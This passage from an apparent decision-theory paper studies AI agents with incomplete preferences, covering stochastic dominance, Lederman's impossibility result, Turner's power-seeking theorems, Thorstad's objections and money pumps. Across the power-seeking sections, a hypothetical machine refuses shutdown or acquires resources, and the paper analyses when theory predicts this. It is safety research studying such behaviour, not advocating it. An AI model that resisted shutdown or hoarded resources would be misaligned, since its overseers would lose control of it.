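Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. Suppose a doctor knows that neither spinach nor kale is healthier for you than the other. If she tells you to eat spinach, she has gone beyond advising you on your health. In the same way, a theory that requires you to drive east makes a demand that your concern for value does not support. Her principle, LINK, is that if only value is at stake and you are certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose either one.

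LINK gives a machine with a preferential gap a reason to think that it may leave the wire behind. LINK has less force if the machine's goal is indeterminate. On the paperclip reading, the right crate is better by 11 if the coin landed heads and worse by 9 if it landed tails. On the staple reading, the results for heads and tails are swapped. So on each reading one crate certainly has better contents, but the machine doesn't know which. LINK's condition is therefore not met on either reading, and the principle does not permit the machine to refuse the wire. Schoenfield doubts that appealing to indeterminacy helps, because it would then be determinately true that you ought to drive east even though neither outcome is determinately better. But we should expect this combination when the lift has positive expected value on every reading and which programme is better depends on the reading.

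### Problems with judging state by state

Another argument for permitting refusal is that you may defer to a better-informed version of yourself. If you could see inside both boxes, you would have no preference between them, so you may lack a preference now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, point out that you can't copy every attitude of your informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you an improved version of A on heads and the ordinary version on tails, while another does the reverse. You know that you would prefer one gamble to the other if you had seen the coin, but you should be indifferent until you do. This objection does not settle the matter, because a defender of deference could answer that you should copy an attitude only if it is the same in every state. Your preference between the gambles depends on how the coin lands, whereas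 you would lack a preference between the boxes either way.

A more serious problem is that judging state by state conflicts with stochastic dominance. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) credits Ralf Bader with emphasising this problem. One lottery stochastically dominates another if we can pair off equal portions of their probability so that each portion of the first leads to an outcome at least as good as its partner in the second, and at least one leads to a better outcome. Francis and Gustafsson compare a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails with one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but anyone who wants money should choose it, because $4 beats $3, $2 beats $1, and the chances are equal. The right crate stochastically dominates the left in the same way, since each press with wire is better than the same press without it.

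This argument requires the agent not to care which side of the coin goes with which prize. Someone who judges state by state could deny that this is required when the prizes are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson therefore argue for that indifference from weaker assumptions. Let C be an empty crate, which is no better than either press in any respect. They assume that the agent does not care which of two equally likely states gives it a press and which gives it C. They also assume the sure-thing principle, on which a state where two options have the same result makes no difference to the comparison between them. Now consider three equally likely states, with the prizes listed in order:

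(A, B, C) → (C, B, A) → (B, C, A) → (B, A, C).

Each step swaps C with a press and leaves the remaining state unchanged, so the agent is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, it is indifferent between the first lottery and the last, which differ only in that A and B have swapped places. The agent therefore doesn't care which state gives it which press, so it is indifferent between the left crate and the right crate without its wire. Adding the wire makes the right crate better in both states, so the agent must prefer it to the left one.

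A defender of Competitiveness can resist this conclusion only by rejecting transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or by letting the agent care how the coin lands even when it can rank the prizes. The claim that the machine may refuse the wire is attractive, but it does not seem attractive enough to justify any of these moves. However, this argument is about what is rational, and someone could still build a machine that compares outcomes one state at a time.

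Such a machine would also need a rule for options that are better in some states and unranked in the rest. Bales and colleagues suggest that an agent must take an option that is better than its alternative in at least one state and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule can produce cyclic preferences. The lotteries (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+) are an example, where A+ is the paperclip press with wire and the three states are equally likely. The first lottery is better than the second in the first state, the second is better than the third in the second state, and the third is better than the first in the third state. In each comparison, the outcomes in the other two states are unranked. All three lotteries give the same chance of each outcome, so an agent that compares whole lotteries is indifferent between them.

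Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* avoids the circle with a weaker principle that merely permits an agent to choose such an option. The underlying relation is unusual because two options can "dominate" each other, as the crates do when neither is preferred in any state. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the reasons given for the permission also seem to be reasons for a preference, which would bring the circle back.

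### Lederman's impossibility result

An agent can accept stochastic dominance, and so take the right crate, while turning down other gains that have higher expected utility on every reading of its preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers someone who has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. She has no preference between keeping her current holdings, (0, 0), and gaining four apples for two oranges, (4, −2), or between keeping them and gaining four oranges for two apples, (−2, 4). A fair coin toss between these trades gives (1, 1) on average, which she would prefer to her current holdings. Should she therefore prefer the coin toss to her current holdings?

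Lederman suggests a reason she should not. She will end up with only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has. He turns this into a principle called Negative Dominance: an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that the principle is inconsistent with the following four conditions taken together.

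- More of one fruit and no less of the other is better.
- The agent has a preferential gap whenever one option has more apples and the other has more oranges.
- If only one kind of fruit varies, the agent is indifferent between a lottery and its average result.
- Independence holds, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change how the agent ranks them.

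We can see the conflict by starting with a lottery over (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), each with probability 1/4. The first two outcomes differ only in apples, the last two differ only in oranges, and each pair averages to (0, 0). By the third condition and independence, the agent is indifferent between the lottery and (0, 0). Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4) improves both outcomes, so by independence the new lottery is better than (0, 0).

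Its four outcomes form two pairs. The outcomes (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples and average to (−2, 4), while (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges and average to (4, −2). The agent must therefore prefer an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) to keeping (0, 0). But it prefers neither outcome to (0, 0), so this preference violates Negative Dominance.

The second condition is stronger than the proof needs. An agent may have a rate of exchange for many trades, as long as it has gaps between its current holdings and two lopsided trades like these.

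Theories that represent an agent by a set of utility functions satisfy independence, so they must violate Negative Dominance when the other conditions hold. Francis and Gustafsson defend this violation with an example about a job. You can have a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Under Negative Dominance, you can prefer the sure package to the gamble only if you prefer it to at least one of the gamble's outcomes. But if you value both money and holidays linearly, you would presumably prefer the sure package to the gamble even if you don't prefer it to either outcome.

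Lederman instead explores keeping Negative Dominance and giving up independence. He proves that an agent can consistently follow Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance while using averages only for lotteries whose outcomes it can all rank against one another. The drawback is that, in his theory, the agent is indifferent between (0, 0) and each half of the first four-outcome lottery, but not between (0, 0) and the two halves mixed together. He notes that attitudes to risk do not obviously explain this failure of independence. Competitiveness also supports keeping Negative Dominance because, as Tarsney and colleagues point out, anyone who accepts the state-by-state principle must also accept Negative Dominance.

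One could also deny that preferences have gaps. Tarsney and colleagues offer an argument against incomparable values in which two people may each become an artist or a banker. Under the first lottery, a coin toss decides which of them becomes the artist and which the banker. Under the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Each person has better prospects under the second lottery, but if the two lives are incomparable, it seems that no outcome of the second is better than any outcome of the first. We then have to reject the incomparability, the principle that better prospects for everyone are better overall, or Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. They find both principles plausible, but think that someone committed to incomparability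 should most naturally reject Negative Dominance, especially if they take incomparability to be indeterminacy between complete rankings.

This fits a machine with an indeterminate goal. Following Negative Dominance would keep it from ending up with many paperclips and few staples, or the reverse, but neither of its possible goals values balance. A machine with a preferential gap might have a reason to avoid lopsided results. A set of utility functions can represent even this, if some of them are not linear. In Lederman's example, the set includes functions with thresholds. One such function could assign 1 to having at least one's current amount of both fruits and 0 to everything else. The coin toss between the two trades has a lower expected value under this function than keeping (0, 0), so the functions no longer all favor the toss.

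### Which gains the machine will take

Suppose the machine can keep its present plant, which gives it (5, 5) for certain, or exchange it for the right crate. The crate's expected utility is (6, 6), but the machine prefers neither of the crate's possible outcomes, (11, 1) and (1, 11), to (5, 5). Three ways of comparing options give different predictions for this choice and the earlier ones.

| How the machine compares options | One press, with or without wire | Right crate or left crate | Right crate or (5, 5) for certain |
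|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility on both readings | Takes the wire | Takes the right crate | Takes the right crate |
| Negative Dominance with stochastic dominance | Takes the wire | Takes the right crate | May refuse |
| State by state | Takes the wire | May refuse | May refuse |

Although all three gains have higher expected utility on every reading, the machine is therefore sure to take them only if it evaluates whole lotteries by expected utility. If it follows Negative Dominance, it may keep a guaranteed balanced position rather than gamble on a specialised one. If it compares outcomes state by state, it may refuse extra resources whenever acquiring them would change what it later makes.

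Permission to refuse under Competitiveness is easily lost, however. Suppose the plant's orders are independent instead of alternating. There is then an even chance that the machine will make the same product whether or not it fetches more wire first, in which case not fetching the wire leads to a worse outcome. Competitiveness therefore no longer permits the machine to go without the wire. Neither does LINK, because the machine is no longer certain that fetching the wire won't lead to a better outcome.

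Repetition has a similar effect if the machine evaluates a series of choices together. Suppose it chooses between two such crates twice, with separate coin tosses, and its utilities add up. If one toss lands heads and the other tails, always taking the right-hand crate, which has the wire, gives it (12, 12), and always taking the left-hand crate gives it (10, 10). If both tosses land the same way, the totals are unranked. Over 100 choices, always taking the wire has about a 63% chance of turning out better on both readings, and over 1,000 choices about a 99.8% chance. It never turns out worse on both. A machine that compares outcomes state by state may therefore refuse any one coil of wire, but Competitiveness does not permit a policy of refusing them all.

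## Theorems about most goals, read as claims about all admissible goals

An agent's pursuit of more resources is easiest to predict when having them is better on every admissible utility function. The best-known theorems about power-seeking show agreement only among most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that most goals favour keeping one's options open, where "most" is a count over different agents, each with one complete goal. When a single agent has several admissible goals, the count is over that agent's own goals, and it may no longer support a prediction.

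### How the theorem counts goals

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. Such a process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. The agent's current state and action fix the probability of each possible next state, whatever happened earlier. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. If a policy leads through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its value is

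R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If chance affects the path, the value is the expectation of this sum. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Suppose someone tells the wire-bending machine to shut down. If it complies, it enters the state *off* and stays there. If it refuses, it can go on to one of two other end states, *a* or *b*. As γ approaches 1, the machine's choice depends only on its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. With a lower γ, the route matters too. If *off* has a reward of 0.9 and *a* has a reward of 1, but the machine must first spend one step in a state worth 0 to reach *a*, going to *a* is better than shutting down only if γ is above 0.9. To avoid this complication, we can assume that the machine maximises its average reward.

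A permutation of a reward function hands out the same rewards to different states. A function that gives 10 to *off*, 5 to *a* and 0 to *b* has six permutations, counting itself, and together they make up its orbit. They correspond to the six strict rankings of the three end states:

- *a* > *b* > *off* and *a* > *off* > *b*
- *b* > *a* > *off* and *b* > *off* > *a*
- *off* > *a* > *b* and *off* > *b* > *a*

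Refusing is best on the first four rankings and complying is best on the last two, so staying on is best on two thirds of the orbit.

Turner and colleagues use such counts to define "most". One option beats another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. An exact tie therefore counts as "most" unless a further condition rules it out. Because they count within orbits, they don't have to say how likely each of infinitely many reward functions is, but they do give every member of an orbit the same weight.

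The proof pairs off members of the orbit. Swapping *off* with *a* in any ranking that puts *off* first gives a distinct ranking that puts *a* first, so at least as many rankings favour refusing as favour *off*. Swapping *off* with *b* gives another equally large set of rankings that favour refusing, making the ratio two to one. With *n* other end states there are *n* such swaps, and the share of rankings that favour staying on is n/(n + 1). This is 90% for nine other states and 99.9% for 999, but it never reaches 100%. Turner and colleagues conjectured that larger sets of options would be favoured by proportionally larger margins, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

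The argument applies beyond shutdown to any choice where the long-run possibilities under one option include a relabelled copy of those under the other, as long as the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining possibilities. If a machine could reach twenty end states with more wire and electricity and only five others without them, getting them would be the better choice under most permutations of its goal.

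Turner and colleagues define power separately, as the average value an agent could achieve from a state across a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of *off* is 1/2, because the machine has to take whatever reward *off* has. A position from which it can choose between *a* and *b* has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers. However, more power does not always make an action optimal, which is the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit again. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

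### From most goals to all of them

Now suppose that all six rankings are admissible readings of one machine's goal. "Refusing is best" is true on four of them and false on two, so by supervaluation it is indeterminate. Adding end states enlarges the theorem's majority, but the statement remains indeterminate unless it is true on every ranking. With 999 alternatives to *off*, it is true on 99.9% of the rankings and therefore still indeterminate.

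If no admissible reading ranks *off* first, only the first four rankings remain, and refusing is best on all of them. "Refusing is best" is then determinately true, though it is still indeterminate whether the machine should go to *a* or to *b*. The result would be the same with two alternatives as with 999. An observer who wants a certain prediction therefore needs evidence against goals that put *off* first.

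If the machine has a preferential gap, weighted averages of its utility functions are also admissible, so the exclusion must cover those averages too. Suppose one function gives *a* 1, *off* 0.9 and *b* 0, while another gives *b* 1, *off* 0.9 and *a* 0. Neither ranks *off* first, but their equally weighted average does, with 0.9 for *off* and 0.5 for each alternative. The machine may therefore shut down under either maximality or E-admissibility. If the machine's goal is instead indeterminate between just these two functions, E-admissibility forbids shutting down, because *off* is best on neither. Maximality still allows it, because neither *a*, *b* nor any lottery between them is better than *off* on both functions.

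### Degrees of truth

Supervaluation treats a statement that is true on two thirds of the admissible readings the same as one that is true on 99.9% of them. Degrees of truth can preserve the difference. If a statement's degree of truth is the share of admissible readings on which it is true, "refusing is best" is true to degree 2/3 in the example and to degree 0.999 with 999 alternatives. This restores a sense in which the machine should "mostly" stay on.

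An observer cannot predict what the machine will do from the degrees of being best alone, because its behaviour also depends on the rule that connects those degrees to choices. Under Williams's Randomize rule, the machine refuses in two thirds of trials. If it always took the first move with the highest degree of being best, it would refuse every time. Under E-admissibility, it could comply every time.

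Even the rule of choosing what is best to the highest degree depends on how we describe the options. Refusing is best to degree 2/3 and complying is best to degree 1/3, so the rule favours refusing. But if the machine compares end states, *off*, *a* and *b* are each best to degree 1/3, so the rule favours none of them. Splitting *b* into two end states that differ only in the colour of the crates would raise the degree for refusing to 3/4, if readings may rank the two colours differently.

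Degrees of truth also don't reflect how much is at stake. Refusing could be slightly better on two thirds of the readings and disastrous on the rest. Comparing the sizes of these gains and losses would require a common scale, which the machine may lack. So degrees of truth recover the theorem's proportions but leave open where the weights come from and why an agent would act on them.

### Procedures that designers can retarget

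Turner and Tadepalli show that the two-thirds result does not depend on the agent choosing optimally. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each option. The procedure is retargetable from *off* to other end states if every parameter setting that favours *off* can be relabelled into settings that favour staying on. If each such setting has *n* suitable relabellings, and the resulting settings are all distinct, then at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit favour staying on as favour *off*.

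This covers agents that minimise their own utility, since minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative. It also covers Boltzmann choice, which picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and the paper's setting for randomness, such an agent chooses *off* with probability 0.993 if *off* is worth 10, 0.007 if it is worth 5, and almost never if it is worth 0. Across the orbit, its average chance of staying on is again 2/3. Other examples are agents that choose at random among all options above a threshold, and agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options.

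The result can also apply to a training process, with the reward function as the parameter. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects items from a series of rooms. Suppose a learning algorithm can explore the first room, which has a key, and three others, one of which has a sword. If the key earns more reward than the sword, the trained agent may stay in the first room. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. A weaker algorithm that never learns to leave the first room isn't retargetable, because no reward function would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will usually be more retargetable, since people value them for being able to learn many different tasks.

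How a retargetable procedure tends to behave depends on what its designer can retarget. Suppose four of the player's five initial actions in the game lead to death. A procedure retargetable over actions will tend to choose one of those four, because they outnumber the fifth, whereas one retargetable over final outcomes will tend to keep the player alive, because most outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

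All the choice rules on their list use a single utility function. Their broadest result about such rules covers any procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities under one function. Their general theorem is more abstract and requires only a parameter that we can permute. We can permute a set of utility functions by relabelling the outcomes in every function at once, so the theorem can cover an agent with an admissible set, but only if its decision rule is retargetable, which must be checked for each rule.

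### Permuting a whole admissible set

The following calculation is our own, since Turner and Tadepalli do not work through a case with an admissible set. Suppose an agent has two admissible rankings, x > y > z and y > x > z. It definitely prefers both x and y to z but has no preference between x and y. We can assign the labels x, y and z to *off*, *a* and *b* in six ways. Swapping x and y leaves the set unchanged, so the six assignments give three different admissible sets, each appearing twice.

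| End state labelled z | Admissible rankings | Permitted by maximality | Chance of staying on if the agent picks at random | Under inertia, with *off* as the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *off* | a > b > off, b > a > off | a or b | 1 | Leaves *off* |
| *a* | off > b > a, b > off > a | off or b | 1/2 | Remains at *off* |
| *b* | off > a > b, a > off > b | off or a | 1/2 | Remains at *off* |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

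If the agent picks at random among the options that maximality permits, its average chance of staying on is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, exactly as for an agent with a complete ranking. This is because the rule ignores which end state has which label, so over all the permutations it must choose each end state equally often. With *n* alternatives to *off*, the average chance of staying on is *n*/(*n* + 1), however many gaps the agent's preferences have. But staying on is more likely than shutting down in only one of the three cases here, and equally likely in the other two.

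Inertia gives a different result because it treats one option specially. If *off* is the default, as when someone has already pressed the button and the machine will shut down unless it acts, the agent leaves *off* only for an end state that is better on both rankings. This happens only when *off* is labelled z, so the share that stays on falls to one third and the majority now favours shutdown. The rule also isn't retargetable, because two of the three sets keep the agent at *off* and only one makes it leave, and no one-to-one relabelling can turn two sets into one. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a procedure that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice whatever its parameter. Inertia is less extreme, but it also keeps making the same choice, the default, wherever the agent has a gap between the default and everything it might prefer.

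A default can also make the machine more likely to stay on. Suppose the machine starts at *a* and treats it as the default. It then always stays on when *off* or *b* is labelled z. When *a* is labelled z, both *off* and *b* are better on both rankings, so if the machine must move and picks between them at random, it stays on half the time. Its average chance of staying on across the three cases is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6, which is higher than for an agent without gaps.

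The size of the effect depends on how many end states the agent leaves unranked at the top. Suppose there are 100 end states including *off*, and the agent has no preference among the best *k* but prefers each of them to all the rest. With *off* as the default, the agent stays on unless *off* is among those *k*, so the share of such preferences under which it stays on is 1 − k/100. Raising *k* from 1 to 2 reduces the share only from 99% to 98%, while raising it to 50 reduces the share to 50%. If the agent has no preferences among the hundred, it never stays on. When there are many options, a few gaps in the agent's preferences therefore do little to weaken the theorem's majority, even under inertia.

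### Larger menus of different outcomes

Some of Tarsney's results about menus of lotteries use permutations in a similar way. One menu offers more power than another in his third sense if it contains everything on the other menu after some relabelling of the outcomes. His Proposition 3 states that an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is at least as likely to choose the more powerful menu as the less powerful one, but it is not necessarily more likely to do so. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of the two for going down, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally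 likely.

Proposition 4 requires the relabelled copy of the smaller menu to lie in the interior of the larger one. The random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the larger menu, though not certain to. This is because the larger menu also contains lotteries slightly better than those in the copy, which is enough to change the choice for utility functions that are nearly balanced between the smaller menu and its copy. Suppose the smaller menu has only the lottery (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while the larger one has every lottery close to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). An agent that wants only outcome 1 will still choose the smaller menu. If that goal is admissible, the larger menu isn't better under every admissible goal. Relabelling outcomes therefore preserves a majority but not the unanimity that Tarsney proves when the larger menu surrounds the smaller one without relabelling.

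Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of all possible decision trees by power can predict which of two trees a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how its utility function arises. The proof compares two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In one, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

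| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please eliminates the only bad outcome and is then certain of a good one. The agent that is hard to please does better by making the only good outcome more likely. Most random agents will therefore choose the power to eliminate if nearly all of them are easy to please, and the power to favour if nearly all are hard to please. Both distributions are compatible with Tarsney's assumptions.

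The same numbers can describe one agent with two admissible functions, which assign the four outcomes the values (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0). Both functions rank no outcome above the first and none below the fourth, and they never rank two outcomes in opposite orders. They differ only in the value they give the middle two. Eliminating the fourth outcome is worth 1 on the first function and 1/3 on the second, while favouring the first outcome is worth 5/6 and 1/2. The functions rank these two kinds of power in opposite orders, so the agent has a preferential gap between them. An observer may know that the agent wants power and still be unable to predict which kind it will pursue.

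### Desires drawn at random

Gallow models ignorance about goals differently. He draws Sia's desire for each possible world independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. In Proposition 3, he concludes that for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

Gallow's even odds are consistent with the two-thirds majority for staying on, because his result compares shutting down with one particular alternative, while Turner and colleagues' result compares it with the best of several. Of the six rankings of *off*, *a* and *b*, three put *a* above *off* and three put *b* above *off*, but four put at least one of them above *off*. Gallow also finds that random desires favour choices that allow more choices later, although he denies that this amounts to a bias towards resources or survival.

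He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. His Proposition 4 adds the assumptions that desires follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, and that no two acts could lead to the same world. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. An act that is certain to lead to one world scores 1 on this measure, a coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71, and an even lottery over four worlds scores 0.5. Averaging over many worlds pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, so an act with a more certain result is more likely to be the best available. It is also more likely to be the worst.

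It is unclear whether this favours the usual instrumental goals. Gallow points out that Sia may not know what she would choose after improving her own intelligence, so the improvement could leave more to chance. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her survival could also make the future less predictable than her destruction would.

By Proposition 5, if Sia has *n* acts to choose from and no two could lead to the same world, she has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This is because an act beats any one rival with probability 1/2, and learning that it beats one is evidence that its expected utility is high, which makes it more likely to beat the others too. Its chance of beating all *n* − 1 rivals is therefore at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If all the desires that Sia might have were admissible readings of one agent, each act would be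 best on some reading, so E-admissibility would permit every act. Predicting the agent's choice from the biases that Gallow finds would then require a rule that turns the share of readings on which an act is best into the chance that the agent chooses it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as evidence of catastrophic risk. His first is that it establishes the wrong premise. The theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and being in a good position to achieve one's goals, not the permanent disempowerment of humanity. An agent could want that position to help people or save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

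The objection succeeds against the catastrophic claim but is weaker against a claim about resources in general. The theorem applies to any fork with the right structure, so if acquiring resources opens up a larger set of end states, the count favours acquiring them. Someone still has to show that real choices about resources have this structure. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

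Thorstad next reverses the count by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternatives are *a* and *b*, a dream state comes first in 98% of strict rankings. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, and engineers could remove the threat by building it. If defenders of the theorem reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, they give up the assumption that every state counts separately, which the original argument also used.

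They could answer that states should count separately only when plausible goals distinguish them. If all the dream states must have the same value, there are again only three values to permute, and two thirds of the rankings favour staying out. This seems reasonable, but it makes the count depend on prior knowledge of which states goals are likely to distinguish. Thorstad is right that the structure of the environment can't supply this knowledge.

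Dreamland makes no such difference when we ask what all admissible goals favour. If every permutation is admissible, it is indeterminate whether the machine should enter, with either one dream state or 98. If every admissible reading ranks *a* or *b* above all the dream states, staying out is best on every reading, however many dream states we add. Adding options can affect claims about most goals because it can change what the majority favours without changing anyone's goals.

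Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, even if most permutations of them would favour something else. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing and murdering her as options, three quarters of the permutations of his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He could not easily have had the permuted values, and he expects this to be true of an intelligent machine with a reasonable capacity for learning values and reasonably good training.

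Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. They limit the claim about an arbitrary reward function to cases where there is no prior information. They add that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but may find it hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli give another reason to care about permutations: they expect different rewards in training to produce agents with different goals. Neither point justifies giving all permutations equal weight. Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys for its own sake. The agent learned a goal closely related to the intended one, which is no evidence that training is equally likely to produce every permutation.

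The objection is weaker when the permuted goals are admissible readings of the agent. If a machine's dispositions fit both a > b > *off* and b > a > *off*, swapping *a* and *b* turns one reading of the machine into the other, so we don't need a claim about how it might have turned out. Both readings rank *off* last, so an observer can predict that the machine will refuse to shut down if it avoids options that are worse on every reading. Permuting these rankings can also put *off* first, but such a ranking affects the prediction only if it also fits the machine's dispositions.

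## Money pumps, plans and the value of a larger menu

So far the wire-bending machine has mostly faced one choice at a time, and gaps in its preferences have only made its choices harder to predict. Over a series of choices, the gaps might also make it lose resources. If capable agents closed their gaps to avoid such losses, an observer could go back to assuming that each agent has a complete ranking. Whether an agent needs to close its gaps to avoid losses depends on how well it can plan, as does whether an agent with gaps wants more options.

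### Losing the wire in two trades

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The argument starts with an option A, a slightly worse version called A−, and an option B that the agent does not rank against either. The machine has three options like these. Acquire (14, 9) is better than Stay (10, 6) on both the paperclip and staple readings, while Tilt (20, 4) is unranked against both.

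Suppose the machine already has the extra wire and electricity, so it starts at Acquire. A dealer offers to convert some staple presses into paperclip presses in exchange for the extra wire and electricity, which would move the machine to Tilt. The machine does not prefer Acquire to Tilt, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to convert the presses back, which would move the machine to Stay. The machine does not prefer Tilt to Stay, so it may accept again. It has then lost its extra wire and electricity and gained nothing on either reading.

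Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. This one is non-forcing, because the machine may refuse either trade. It is also a poor scheme for the dealer, who might convert the presses only for the machine to choose to keep them. But a machine that picked at random each time would make both trades in a quarter of trials.

### Gustafsson's argument from precaution

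Gustafsson argues that a machine that knows both offers are coming should refuse to trade Acquire for Tilt. Making both trades is irrational, because it means knowingly paying for something the machine could have kept. If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The irrational choice can't be trading Tilt for Stay, because Acquire is no longer available by then and the machine does not prefer Tilt to Stay. So it must be giving up Acquire. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so giving up Acquire is irrational even if the machine would have stopped at Tilt.

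The argument relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect what it may rationally choose. It supports a precautionary rule that an agent should not take a path that might leave it with something worse than the alternative and can't leave it with anything better. A machine that follows this rule keeps Acquire and avoids the pump.

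However, Gustafsson shows that a different money pump forces the cautious agent to pay. Suppose the dealer makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. We chose the numbers in this example.

| Offer | Result if the machine accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire, less a small fee: (13, 8) |
| 2 | Acquire, less a larger fee: (12, 7) |
| 3 | Tilt: (20, 4) |
| 4 | Tilt, less a small fee: (19, 3) |
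| Refuses all four | Acquire: (14, 9) |

The machine reasons backwards from the end. At offer 4, it does not rank (19, 3) against (14, 9), so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with (19, 3), which is worse than Tilt, and could not leave it with anything better, so it would accept offer 3. At offer 2, it is therefore choosing between (12, 7) and Tilt, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could leave it with (12, 7), which is worse than (13, 8), and could not leave it with anything better. So it accepts offer 1 and pays a fee to keep what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme could make an agent pay a large sum at the outset.

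The machine pays only because it is not confident that it would refuse four times. Its preferences would not make it accept any of the later offers, so a machine that could decide now to refuse them all would keep its money.

Wlodek Rabinowicz questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. His example can be applied to the machine's two readings. Moving from Acquire to Tilt is a gain under the paperclip reading, and moving from Tilt to Stay is a gain under the staple reading, but the whole series is a loss under both. The series could therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on the whole series has no practical use if it never rules out a choice at any particular moment.

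### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) introduced resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers to do something else, which is the main reason resolute choice is controversial. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice and defends separability.

A machine with a gap can be resolute more easily, because it does not have to overrule any preference. If it has moved to Tilt and planned to stop there, keeping to the plan means turning down Stay, which it does not prefer to Tilt. It does have to remember what it gave up.

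Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, turns this into a general policy that an agent should never choose an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. A machine that gave up Acquire may therefore keep Tilt but may not move on to Stay. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps. He also shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

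His proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent turned down X to choose between Y and Z. The policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must take Z, although it prefers Y to Z. Since Z is worse than Y, and Y is worse than X, both options were worse than X. An agent that could see ahead would not have given up X for that choice.

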